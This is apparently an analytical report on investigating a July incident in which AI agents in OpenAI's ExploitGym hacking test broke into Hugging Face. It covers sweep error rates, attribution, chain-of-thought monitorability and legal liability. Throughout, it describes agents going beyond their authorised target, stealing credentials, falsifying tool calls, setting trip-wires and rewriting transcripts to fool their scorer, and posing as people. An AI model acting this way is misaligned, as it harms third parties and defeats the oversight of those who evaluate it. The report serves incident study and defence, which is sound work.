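Investigators can also test the model by planting examples of the behaviour in copies of some transcripts before a sweep and counting how many it reports. A low score means they cannot trust a sweep that finds nothing, whether the model missed the examples or concealed them. A high score is weaker evidence that the sweep is reliable, because a model concealing real cases might recognise the planted ones and report only those.

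### Correcting a count for classifier errors

A classifier can miss real cases and flag transcripts that don't contain the behaviour, and both mistakes affect any count based on it. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 misses one in five of the real cases and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others.

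The share of transcripts that the sweep flags is therefore the sum of the real cases it catches and the innocent transcripts it gets wrong:

*observed rate* = *true rate* × *sensitivity* + (1 − *true rate*) × (1 − *specificity*).

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for screening tests:

*true rate* = (*observed rate* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

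Suppose that a sweep flags 7 percent of transcripts. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.06 / 0.79, or 7.6 percent. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the specificity is 0.95, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.75, or only 2.7 percent. For a set of 1,300 transcripts, the numbers look like this (own arithmetic, rounded):

| | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.95 |
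|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts | 91 | 91 |
| Real cases among them | 79 | 28 |
| False alarms among them | 12 | 63 |
| Real cases missed | 20 | 7 |
| All real cases | 99 | 35 |

Both sweeps flag the same number of transcripts, but in the second most of the flags are false alarms. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all the transcripts don't contain it, so even a small error rate on those transcripts produces many false alarms. With a specificity of 0.93, false alarms alone would account for the whole 7 percent. If the formula gives a negative number, the estimate of specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

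When a behaviour is common, missed cases affect the count much more than false alarms do. If a sweep with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 700 of 1,300 transcripts, the corrected count is about 870 with a specificity of 0.99 and about 850 with a specificity of 0.95 (own arithmetic). METR did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its sweeps, so nobody can apply the correction to its figure of 700 attackers.

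Long transcripts make false alarms more likely. METR's model judged one context window at a time, and an investigator might count an agent as flagged if any of its windows is. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent windows at random, it will flag almost 10 percent of innocent transcripts that span ten windows, so specificity falls from 0.99 per window to about 0.90 per transcript (own arithmetic). The longest-running agents will look the most suspicious simply because the model judges more of their windows.

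The sweep for warnings to humans seems to have done much better than that. Four to seven of its ten hits were false. If each false hit was in a different transcript, the specificity was about 99.5 to 99.7 percent per transcript (own arithmetic). This suggests that Sol raises few false alarms when the question is narrow and concrete. The specificity doesn't measure how many real cases the sweep missed, and Sol may do worse on broader questions, such as whether an agent was deceptive.

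Measuring specificity directly takes a large sample. If people check 100 innocent transcripts and find one false alarm, the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity runs from about 94.6 to almost 100 percent. In the example above, the true rate could then be anywhere between 2 and 9 percent. With ten false alarms in 1,000 transcripts, the range would narrow to between 6.6 and 8.2 percent (own arithmetic, assuming sensitivity is exactly 0.8).

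For rare behaviours, it is usually easier to check every flagged transcript. If people check all 91 and confirm 79, they can divide 79 by the sensitivity of 0.8 to get an estimate of 99, without knowing the specificity. The same method gives 35 in the other case. METR's count of 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls is closer to a confirmed count like this, because it came from follow-up work and each case showed clear evidence.

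Sensitivity is harder to measure, because investigators need real cases found some other way. If they know of ten and the sweep caught eight, the estimate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. With 79 confirmed cases, the true total could then be anywhere from about 80 to 180 (own arithmetic). Known cases also tend to be the obvious ones, which makes a sweep look more sensitive than it is. Reporting the number of confirmed cases as a minimum, as METR did here, avoids claiming more than the evidence supports.

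### When a model refuses to read the evidence

Investigators of a hacking incident have to give the model stolen passwords, attack commands and malicious code. Safety filters on commercial models may block this material, because an investigator's request can look like an attacker's. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July when it tried to analyse the attack through commercial providers. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

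METR had similar trouble at first with the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it access without those filters, which METR calls crucial to its work, and for part of the analysis also supplied a version with its safety restrictions removed. Only a developer can grant this kind of access to a commercial model, so an outside investigator on bad terms with the developer, or a victim who does not yet know whose model attacked it, may have to work without it. Using Sol without its cyber filters also makes the conflict of interest a little worse, because those filters were also off when Sol joined the attack.

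Partial refusals can distort a sweep without anybody noticing. If software records a refusal as an empty list, a window full of attack commands looks the same as one where nothing happened. The windows most likely to trigger a filter are also the most likely to contain what the investigators are looking for, so the count will be too low. Sweep software should record refusals separately, and investigators should send those windows to another model or read them themselves.

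Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test, before they need it, a capable model that they can run themselves. Rob T. Lee gives the same advice in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, and argues that a provider's promise of special access is no substitute for a tested model. Lee acknowledges that he helped write the post-mortem he is recommending, but the reasoning is sound. A company that starts looking for a model during an attack loses time and doesn't know how often the model it finds will be wrong.

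A test should include misleading material as well as attack commands. According to Lee, Hugging Face's 17,000 events were full of the agents' commentary and of code from the hacking test that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face says its analysis agents could separate real damage from decoy activity. Even so, Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the test code from real rootkits. It was sensible not to rely on the analysis there, because a missed rootkit could let an intruder back in, which would be worse than some unnecessary rebuilding.

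## Attributing actions to agents rather than to people

An investigator who reports that an AI agent attacked a company is making four claims: that the actions came from a particular account or machine, that an AI agent performed them, that the agent was a particular model in a particular run, and that no person directed it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an investigator can be right about one and wrong about another.

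| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The action came from this account or machine | Logins, network addresses and credentials that match in logs held by different organisations | A stolen password, or traffic routed through somebody else's machine |
| An AI agent performed it | A transcript whose tool calls match the victim's logs, or commands that adapt to unexpected errors | A script that could have sent the same commands, or a person typing them |
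| This model and this run performed it | The developer's record of which model produced the transcript, matched to the victim's logs by time and content | Several models using the same passwords and tools, a wrong label, or a falsified record |
| No person directed it | The agent's full instructions and every later message it received, with reasoning that leads from the task to the action | A person's message in the run, or in a channel the transcript does not cover |

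Before attributing an attack to an agent, an investigator has to rule out three main alternatives. The first is a stolen account, in which case the login records identify the account's owner, who may know nothing about the attack. The second is an ordinary script, which can send thousands of requests overnight without any AI model. The third is a person using an agent as a tool, in which case the records of the account, the agent and the model can all be correct even though the attack was the person's idea.

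The apparent source of a request can be misleading, as it was in the July attack. In one case, according to OpenAI, an agent put a small program into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the program, which requested data from outside services, and the agent read the replies from the screenshot. Anyone who traced such a request to its sender would have found the screenshot service. Much of the other traffic passed through the outside server, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal who had no part in the attack.

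Telling an agent from a script is also hard, because agents write scripts. On 11 July an agent installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program makes 17,280 requests a day (own arithmetic) without a model choosing any of them. An investigator who saw only those requests would reasonably conclude that a script was responsible. The commands the program collected are more informative, because an agent can read an unfamiliar error and write a new command to get around it, while a script can only follow the branches its author wrote.

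The techniques used in a break-in do little to show whether an agent or a person carried it out. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the operator's speed and autonomy were new in the July attack, but either a human or a model could have used the same techniques.

### What Hugging Face could establish by 16 July

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face blamed the attack on an autonomous agent system and gave several reasons. The attackers' software seemed to be built on a security research harness, the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results. The attack consisted of many thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated working environments). The intruders' command channel also moved itself between public services.

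The harness is the best of these reasons, because such software does little without a model. A large number of actions and disposable machines would fit an ordinary automated attack just as well. Hugging Face also had the agents' commentary throughout the recovered logs. The disclosure does not mention this commentary, but comments on what a command returned and what to try next are hard to explain without a language model.

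Hugging Face therefore had good grounds for saying that agents had performed the actions. Its evidence did not support calling the attack agent-driven "end to end", because it had none of the agents' instructions and could not have known whether a person had given them a target. In the same disclosure, the company considered whether "the attacker" had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one, which suggests it still had a human attacker in mind. It also reported the incident to law enforcement, which was sensible because a person might have been behind it.

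### How the two companies linked their incidents

OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, when its monitoring raised an alert about unusual requests for login credentials by accounts connected with the package store. Nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. Responders found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had left an artifact on an outside storage service and had sent an external site the package store's signing key, which can be used to forge administrator logins. The artifact led them to a single account the agents had been using to stage their attacks.

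On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in that account and contacted the company. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own part in the break-in by asking Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. Hugging Face then reported two further matches from its own investigation: the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

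Some of these matches are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where any other intruder could have found them too. OpenAI does not state whether the two credentials that Hugging Face had replaced were among those 14, and it claims only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were looking at one incident. The storage account match has a similar weakness because the account's password was also public. Willison reports that the agents found it in an archive of leaked posts from Pastebin, a text-sharing site.

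The server name is much better evidence, because an outsider would have little reason to know or use the name of a machine inside OpenAI's research network. An intruder could have planted the name to cast suspicion on OpenAI, but that would not explain why OpenAI had separately found its own agents using the same storage account. The three matches together made coincidence very unlikely.

The traces left by Hugging Face's intruder linked it only to OpenAI's network. A rogue employee could have left the same traces, as could an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and was working from its machines. Investigators needed the transcripts to rule out both possibilities.

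### Which model and which run

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The later technical report calls the second model a research prototype never intended for release. "Pre-release" suggests a planned product, so the first statement could easily have given readers the wrong idea of what had attacked Hugging Face.

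The prompts linked the attacking agents to particular test runs. METR found that all or nearly all of these runs had begun with an ExploitGym task, and OpenAI's records identify the model behind each run. From this, METR attributes about 95 percent of the attacking agents to the internal research model and 5 percent to Sol. It cannot rule out that other models did a small part of the work.

METR depended on OpenAI for these labels and could not question the internal model to see whether it wrote in the same way, so a mislabelled transcript might have gone unnoticed. But the labels are more believable because OpenAI named Sol despite having a commercial reason to blame everything on a model it was not selling.

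The 5 percent is Sol's share of the agents and does not measure what they did, so a company that uses Sol can't infer from it that Sol agents were passive. According to OpenAI, the internal model was responsible for the main chain of break-ins. But a Sol agent also ran its own code on a Hugging Face production machine and obtained temporary credentials there, although the system blocked its attempts to go further. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

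Sol also made up a smaller share of the attackers than of the agents that had contact with the message board. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected by text search, 122 (about 10 percent) came from Sol. If 35 of about 700 attackers ran on Sol, roughly 29 percent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62 percent for the internal model (calculated for this report from rounded figures). The agents started at different times and had different budgets, so this doesn't establish that Sol was less willing to join.

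Investigators can blame the wrong model when agents share tools. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging logins that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. This model belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but its later training was different. An investigator who assumed that the agents that stole the key also forged this login would have blamed the wrong model and the wrong run.

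The names on the message board can also be wrong, because the board did not check who was posting. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically. Each published a public key, which others could use to check that later messages came from the holder of the matching private key.

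At least 19 agents published keys by the end of 13 July, and they signed 429 messages, under 1 percent of the total (own arithmetic). Valid signatures from the same key show that two messages came from the same key holder, but they don't identify the model or the run, because nobody verified who had created the key. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Matching a message to the tool call that posted it is better evidence of authorship than a name or a signature.

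### Whether a person directed the attack

OpenAI's staff launched the agents, gave them hacking tasks and switched off the filters that would normally block such work. But there is strong evidence that the staff did not direct the attack on Hugging Face. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one target, and agents recognised that they were going beyond this. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

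The transcripts also show that the main steps, including the search for credentials and the first reading of a file, followed from the agents' own reasoning and other agents' posts. If a person had been directing the attack, these steps should have followed that person's messages.

However, METR does not describe a search for messages from people, and none of its twelve sweeps had that purpose. Its message tracing gives only limited reassurance, because a person could suggest a target in a single message and the tracing covered a sample of 100. With a sample that size, up to 5.4 percent of the 63,000 messages, or about 3,400 (own arithmetic), could have had another source.

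Tracing the few messages that mattered is more useful than enlarging the random sample. METR attributes the posts that shared the credentials and the file-reading method to identified agents. A careful investigator would do the same for every message that introduced a new target, then list everything those agents had read beforehand. The list should include web pages, because the agents had internet access and outsiders can hide instructions for AI agents in a page (prompt injection). There is no sign that this happened in July, but a person could use it to direct an agent without appearing in the agent's instructions.

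### Instructions from one agent to another

Many agents acted on instructions from other agents. An incident form that offers only "human-directed" and "autonomous" has no good category for these actions, because the instruction didn't come from a person and the agent that followed it wasn't acting on its own idea.

METR had an analysis agent study 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It found that 25 of them had apparently joined at least partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. This figure is a rough guide, because an agent could have several reasons and METR did not have time to check the analysis agent's labels in detail. It still suggests that most of the agents joined without being told to.

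By METR's estimate, PHASEONE[big] (part of the name is redacted) sent hundreds of work assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big] (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 49 percent, own calculation). But PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack, so an investigator who looked for a ringleader by counting assignments over the whole week would have picked the wrong agent.

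Some agents treated the board as an authority. One had found login details for an email account and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, and another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The first agent then dropped the plan. The objection had no official standing, but it had the same effect a manager's refusal would have had.

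For each important action, investigators can record the whole chain instead of a single responsible agent. For the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, METR's account gives the following:

| Link in the chain | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original human instruction | OpenAI's researchers, who set an ExploitGym task | The prompt, which did not authorise the search |
| First proposal | PHASEONE10841, on 9 July | Its reasoning and its post to the board |
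| Assignment | Probably MARB051 | A remark by the recipient about reporting to "MARB" |
| Action | 38148c, on 10 July | Its transcript and its post with the credentials |

The assignment is the link with the weakest evidence, because METR added the detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not go back to the transcript to confirm it. Recording the evidence for each link shows readers this kind of gap, which they would miss if they read only that "the agents" found the credentials.

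### Cases in which people were more involved, or seemed to be

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes spying by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic reports that the group used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, such as to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in.

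In this case people used an agent as a tool, however large the AI's share of the work. That share depends on what is counted. If people make six decisions in a campaign of a thousand actions, the AI accounts for 99.4 percent of the actions, yet the people could have stopped the campaign at any of those six decisions. Anthropic did not publish a calculation behind its estimate of 80 to 90 percent, so it isn't clear whether the figure refers to actions, time or effort.

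Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file hashes that other organisations can look for in their own logs. The report also left out the prompts and the victims' names. Outsiders therefore could not check the AI's share of the work or the link to China. Anthropic was in a good position to know that people were involved, because the operators' messages passed through its service, but readers have only its word for what the messages contained. Anthropic did report that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented credentials, which did not help its dramatic account.

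In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported the opposite problem to GTG-1002, where an investigator who saw only the agent's activity might have missed the people behind it. *Incident report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes an agent that posed as people, using accounts that looked like theirs, when dealing with the maintainer of a software project. Names, profiles and natural writing are poor evidence that a person is present, because a language model can produce all of them. The institute could connect the messages to an agent because it was running the test and had its records. A maintainer who receives such a message has no such records and would need help from the platform or the developer.

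People disagreed about the operator's role in a case from February 2026. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for each contribution. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and readers argued over whether the agent had acted alone, a person had told it to write the post, or a person had written the post.

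In a follow-up, Shambaugh examined the account's public activity and found that it had been active day and night for about 59 hours, with the post appearing about eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator also released the agent's personality file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Standing instructions like these make a person partly responsible for the agent's tone, even though they are not an order to attack anybody.

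No outsider has seen a complete, verified transcript, so the operator's account remains unconfirmed. An operator who had ordered the post would have had an obvious reason to deny it. The remaining evidence, the 59 hours of activity, is weaker than it looks.

### How much speed and endurance prove

A person cannot type for 59 hours without sleep, so activity that lasts that long is strong evidence that software was doing the work. But it is very weak evidence that no person was directing the software, because an agent following a person's orders also works through the night. Speed has the same limitation. Anthropic originally wrote that GTG-1002's agents made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. People directed that campaign, even though either rate would be too fast for a person typing.

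A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival explanation is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

*new odds* = *prior odds* × *likelihood ratio*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for any real case. Suppose an investigator knows that an agent performed an action and wants to know whether a person directed it. From experience with similar cases, she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that nobody did. She thinks 60 percent of undirected agents would run for days, compared with 50 percent of directed ones, so running for days has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. She then obtains a full transcript with no message from a person after the original, harmless task. She would expect this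 for every undirected agent but for only 2 percent of directed ones, whose operators found some other way to reach them, so the transcript has a likelihood ratio of 50.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that no person directed it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either piece of evidence | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The agent worked for days without a break | 1.2 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| A full transcript with no human message | 50 | 15 to 1 | 94% |

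The evidence of endurance raises the probability by only three percentage points. Without it, the final odds would still be 12.5 to 1, because nearly all of the support comes from the transcript.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation: once the investigator supposes that a person was or was not directing the agent, knowing how long it ran should not change how likely she is to find a human message. This may not be true, because a director has more occasions to step in during a long run than during a short one. Finding no human messages over 59 hours may therefore be stronger evidence that nobody was directing the agent than finding none over one hour. If so, she should estimate a single ratio for both facts together.

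The result is even more sensitive to whether the transcript is complete. If 10 percent of directed agents would leave a transcript with no human message, perhaps because the operator used another channel or the record has gaps, the ratio falls from 50 to 10 and the final odds to 3 to 1. An investigator with limited time should therefore look for missing messages before measuring how fast or how long the agent worked.

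### Evidential standards in court

The certainty an investigator needs depends on how the finding will be used. In most civil cases in the United States, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that courts do not define as a percentage. The illustrative 94 percent would easily meet the civil standard, but the remaining 6 percent chance that somebody else was responsible is a serious doubt in a criminal trial.

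A court would also want to know where the evidence had been. A chain of custody records who held each item, when they passed it on and what they did to it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering a transcript has to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the transcript is what the party claims. A gap in custody doesn't usually keep an item out, but the other side can argue that the jury should give the item less weight because of it. Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a digital copy in writing, typically after comparing hashes, instead of testifying.

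In the July case, the chain would have to begin with OpenAI's staff, because METR's investigators could not vouch from their own knowledge for how OpenAI had recorded the files they received. They could give expert evidence about what the files contained.

An agent's chain of thought probably falls outside the rule against hearsay. That rule generally keeps out statements made outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but the federal rules define the speaker as a person. The text can still be wrong or misleading, so a court would need another way to test whether it could rely on it.

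Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address part of this problem. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the evidence meets Rule 702, the reliability standard for human experts, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

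Rule 707 is not in force. The judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025, and public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The draft still has to pass through further committees, the Supreme Court and review by Congress, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

If it were in force, it would matter most for the conclusions of analysis agents. A party using GPT-5.6 Sol's count of about 700 attackers without calling an expert would have to show that the classification was reliable, which would be difficult without published error rates. A plain log of the commands an agent ran is less like an expert opinion, and the party offering it would probably only need to authenticate it. Investigators who expect a dispute should keep the log separate from any model's interpretation of it, and record which model, prompt and settings produced each interpretation.

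### Who acted and who is liable

Showing that an agent acted without a person's order does not settle who is legally responsible. A model can't be sued or prosecuted, so either a person or company is liable, or nobody is.

Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the attack with the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm, a self-copying program, in 1988, and it spread much further than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain unauthorised access but not that he meant to cause damage.

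The comparison is weaker on intent. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack test targets in a closed environment, and there is no evidence that any of them meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The lack of human direction could hinder a prosecutor, because it removes the most obvious way to prove that a person intended the access.

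A civil claim for negligence would depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. The important evidence would concern people more than agents, because a court would ask what OpenAI's staff knew before July and what they could have done about it. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May. On 26 May, agents in another run found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that these events are connected to the July attack, and its report does not make clear when staff learned of them. But around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. A claimant would argue that the company had been warned, and would also cite the decision of 27 June to let the test continue.

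An opinion article on WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, similarly argues that it is inappropriate to blame a rogue agent for a human failure to control agents. Some of the article's details are doubtful. For example, it says the agents were allowed to cooperate, when OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. But its main point is compatible with METR's findings, because people can be at fault for how they set up and supervised a test even if nobody told the agents to attack.

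Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that others share the blame. In a case under this law, a finding that no person directed the agents would help explain the attack but would not excuse the company that ran them.

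## Inferring motives and causes

Even if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, investigators have to explain why they did it. The explanation can cover what the agents were trying to achieve, what in the test prompted the attack, or how training had made them likely to behave this way. Transcripts are good evidence of the agents' aims because they include stated reasons. To learn what prompted the attack, investigators need to see how the same agents behave when the test is changed. To learn about the effects of training, they need training records or earlier versions of the model. METR had six days, the transcripts and the message board, so it could say a lot about the agents' aims but little about causes.

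### The case that the agents were after the scorer

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a flag, a piece of data hidden in the target software. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to beat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

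This mistaken belief is central to METR's explanation. An agent that already has the answer has less reason to steal it and more reason to find out how the scorer works. As evidence, METR cites the agents' stated reasons, the work they assigned each other, and their apparent loss of interest when a lead failed.

The stated reasons come from METR's study of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analysis agent tagged every motive it found:

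| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of other runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

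One agent wanted to rewrite its own transcript so that the scorer would think it had used the specified weakness. It described its aim as "find way to make scorer believe target causal". JAN183411, the first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's machines, was looking for records of earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration."

PHASEONE[big] assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the machines that ran the ExploitGym targets. It aimed to replace its target with an easier version that agents had built, so that it could stage a break-in the scorer would accept. The agents found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to stop pursuing the attack.

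### Testing the inference

The loss of interest is weak evidence because PHASEONE[big]'s transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR acknowledges that the run may have finished. The wider fall in activity is also weak evidence, because all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July.

Agents that knew the flags may also have wanted solutions, because a worked example of how to use the specified weakness would have satisfied even a scorer that read transcripts. METR points out that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, no such example could exist. OpenAI's figures support this, since 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. But an agent can't be sure that a task is impossible, and JAN183411's remark about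 logs fits a search for new ideas about its own task at least as well as a search for the scorer.

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face fits both motives. They downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and such files might contain solutions, details of the scoring or both. Hugging Face therefore reasonably concluded, on the evidence it had, that the intruders wanted solutions.

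The motive tags are largely unchecked, and METR says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the 60 agents tagged as mainly interested in the scorer had mainly wanted solutions instead, the two motives would tie at 45 each (this report's calculation). The tags also cover only one hour. The 100 tagged agents do not include those that began looking for Hugging Face credentials on 9 and 10 July, although those agents did more to set the direction of the attack.

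Better evidence comes from the trip-wires that agents set for the scorer. Whatever they wrote about their motives, these agents risked failing their own tasks to get information about the scorer. They could not benefit from it themselves, because each agent's run would be over before any message arrived. Agents kept setting trip-wires from 9 July until the morning the attack began, and one revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer.

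Obtaining this information was therefore clearly an important aim of the group. METR's stronger claim, that it mattered more than solutions in the attack itself, is plausible but depends largely on unchecked tags. A developer should protect the solutions and the scorer's code, and also tell agents plainly how it will score them.

### How far to trust a chain of thought

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what led to the model's answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They selected cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. An investigator who relied on the reasoning to identify the hint's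 influence would have missed most of them.

That result may not carry over to a long attack. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but would struggle to plan a break-in over many hours without writing the plan down. Joining an attack that others already planned is a much simpler decision, so the text may be less complete about why an agent joined than about what it did next.

Gizmodo describes a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. By September 2026, OpenAI had measured a decline in monitorability, the extent to which a reader can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning text. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a substantial decrease from earlier models. Astra was significantly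 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI has not seen the model hide its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

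Forkast reports a related change in controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text when told to. It rose from 16.1 percent in Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. Forkast treats this as an improvement, but it is a problem for investigators because a model that can control its reasoning text can also leave things out of it.

These results are somewhat reassuring about the July transcripts, since Sol had little control over its reasoning text. But Sol ran only about 5 percent of the attackers, and the figures do not cover the internal research model. OpenAI did find that the agents wrote in "highly explicit" terms about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. At least one agent, though, wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts.

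If the reasoning text is only partly reliable, some of METR's conclusions are much safer than others:

| Conclusion | Evidence apart from the reasoning text | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Tool calls and Hugging Face's own logs | Fully |
| Agents tried to fool the scorer | Trip-wires, altered targets and falsified tool calls | Fully |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Instructions that allowed only one weakness | Well |
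| Agents were willing to help each other at their own expense | Risky experiments for the group | Well as a description of conduct, less well as a motive |
| The scorer mattered more than solutions | Trip-wires, which were a separate project | Doubtful |
| Agents rarely thought about deceiving or warning people | Few deceptive acts and no known warnings | Weakly |

Knowledge is easier to establish than motive. If an agent writes that its user authorised only the target server, it must have registered that limit, even if it is unclear what made it go further. Conclusions about what agents did *not* think are the easiest to challenge, because they treat a thought's absence from the text as evidence that the agent never had it.

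### Changing one thing at a time

A stronger method is to run the agents again in the same setting and change one condition at a time. If agents with impossible tasks attack much more often than otherwise identical agents with solvable ones, the impossible task is a cause. Because investigators count what the agents do, they don't have to trust what the agents write.

The experiment would have to take place in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face, so that agents could attack it without harming anybody. Investigators could vary three conditions:

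- **The task.** Half the agents get an impossible task. The others get the same target software, altered so that the specified weakness works. The July agents built such versions themselves, so this is feasible.
- **The board.** Half the agents can find a copy of the July message board. The others find an ordinary package store.
- **The prohibition.** Half the agents get the July instructions, which restricted the method. The others also get a sentence forbidding them to enter any system except the target.

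Combining these conditions gives eight groups, and investigators would assign each run to a group at random. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the result. Each is the share of agents that attack the imitation Hugging Face.

| Task and board | July instructions | With the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, board | 60% | 30% |
| Impossible task, no board | 8% | 2% |
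| Solvable task, board | 20% | 10% |
| Solvable task, no board | 2% | 0% |

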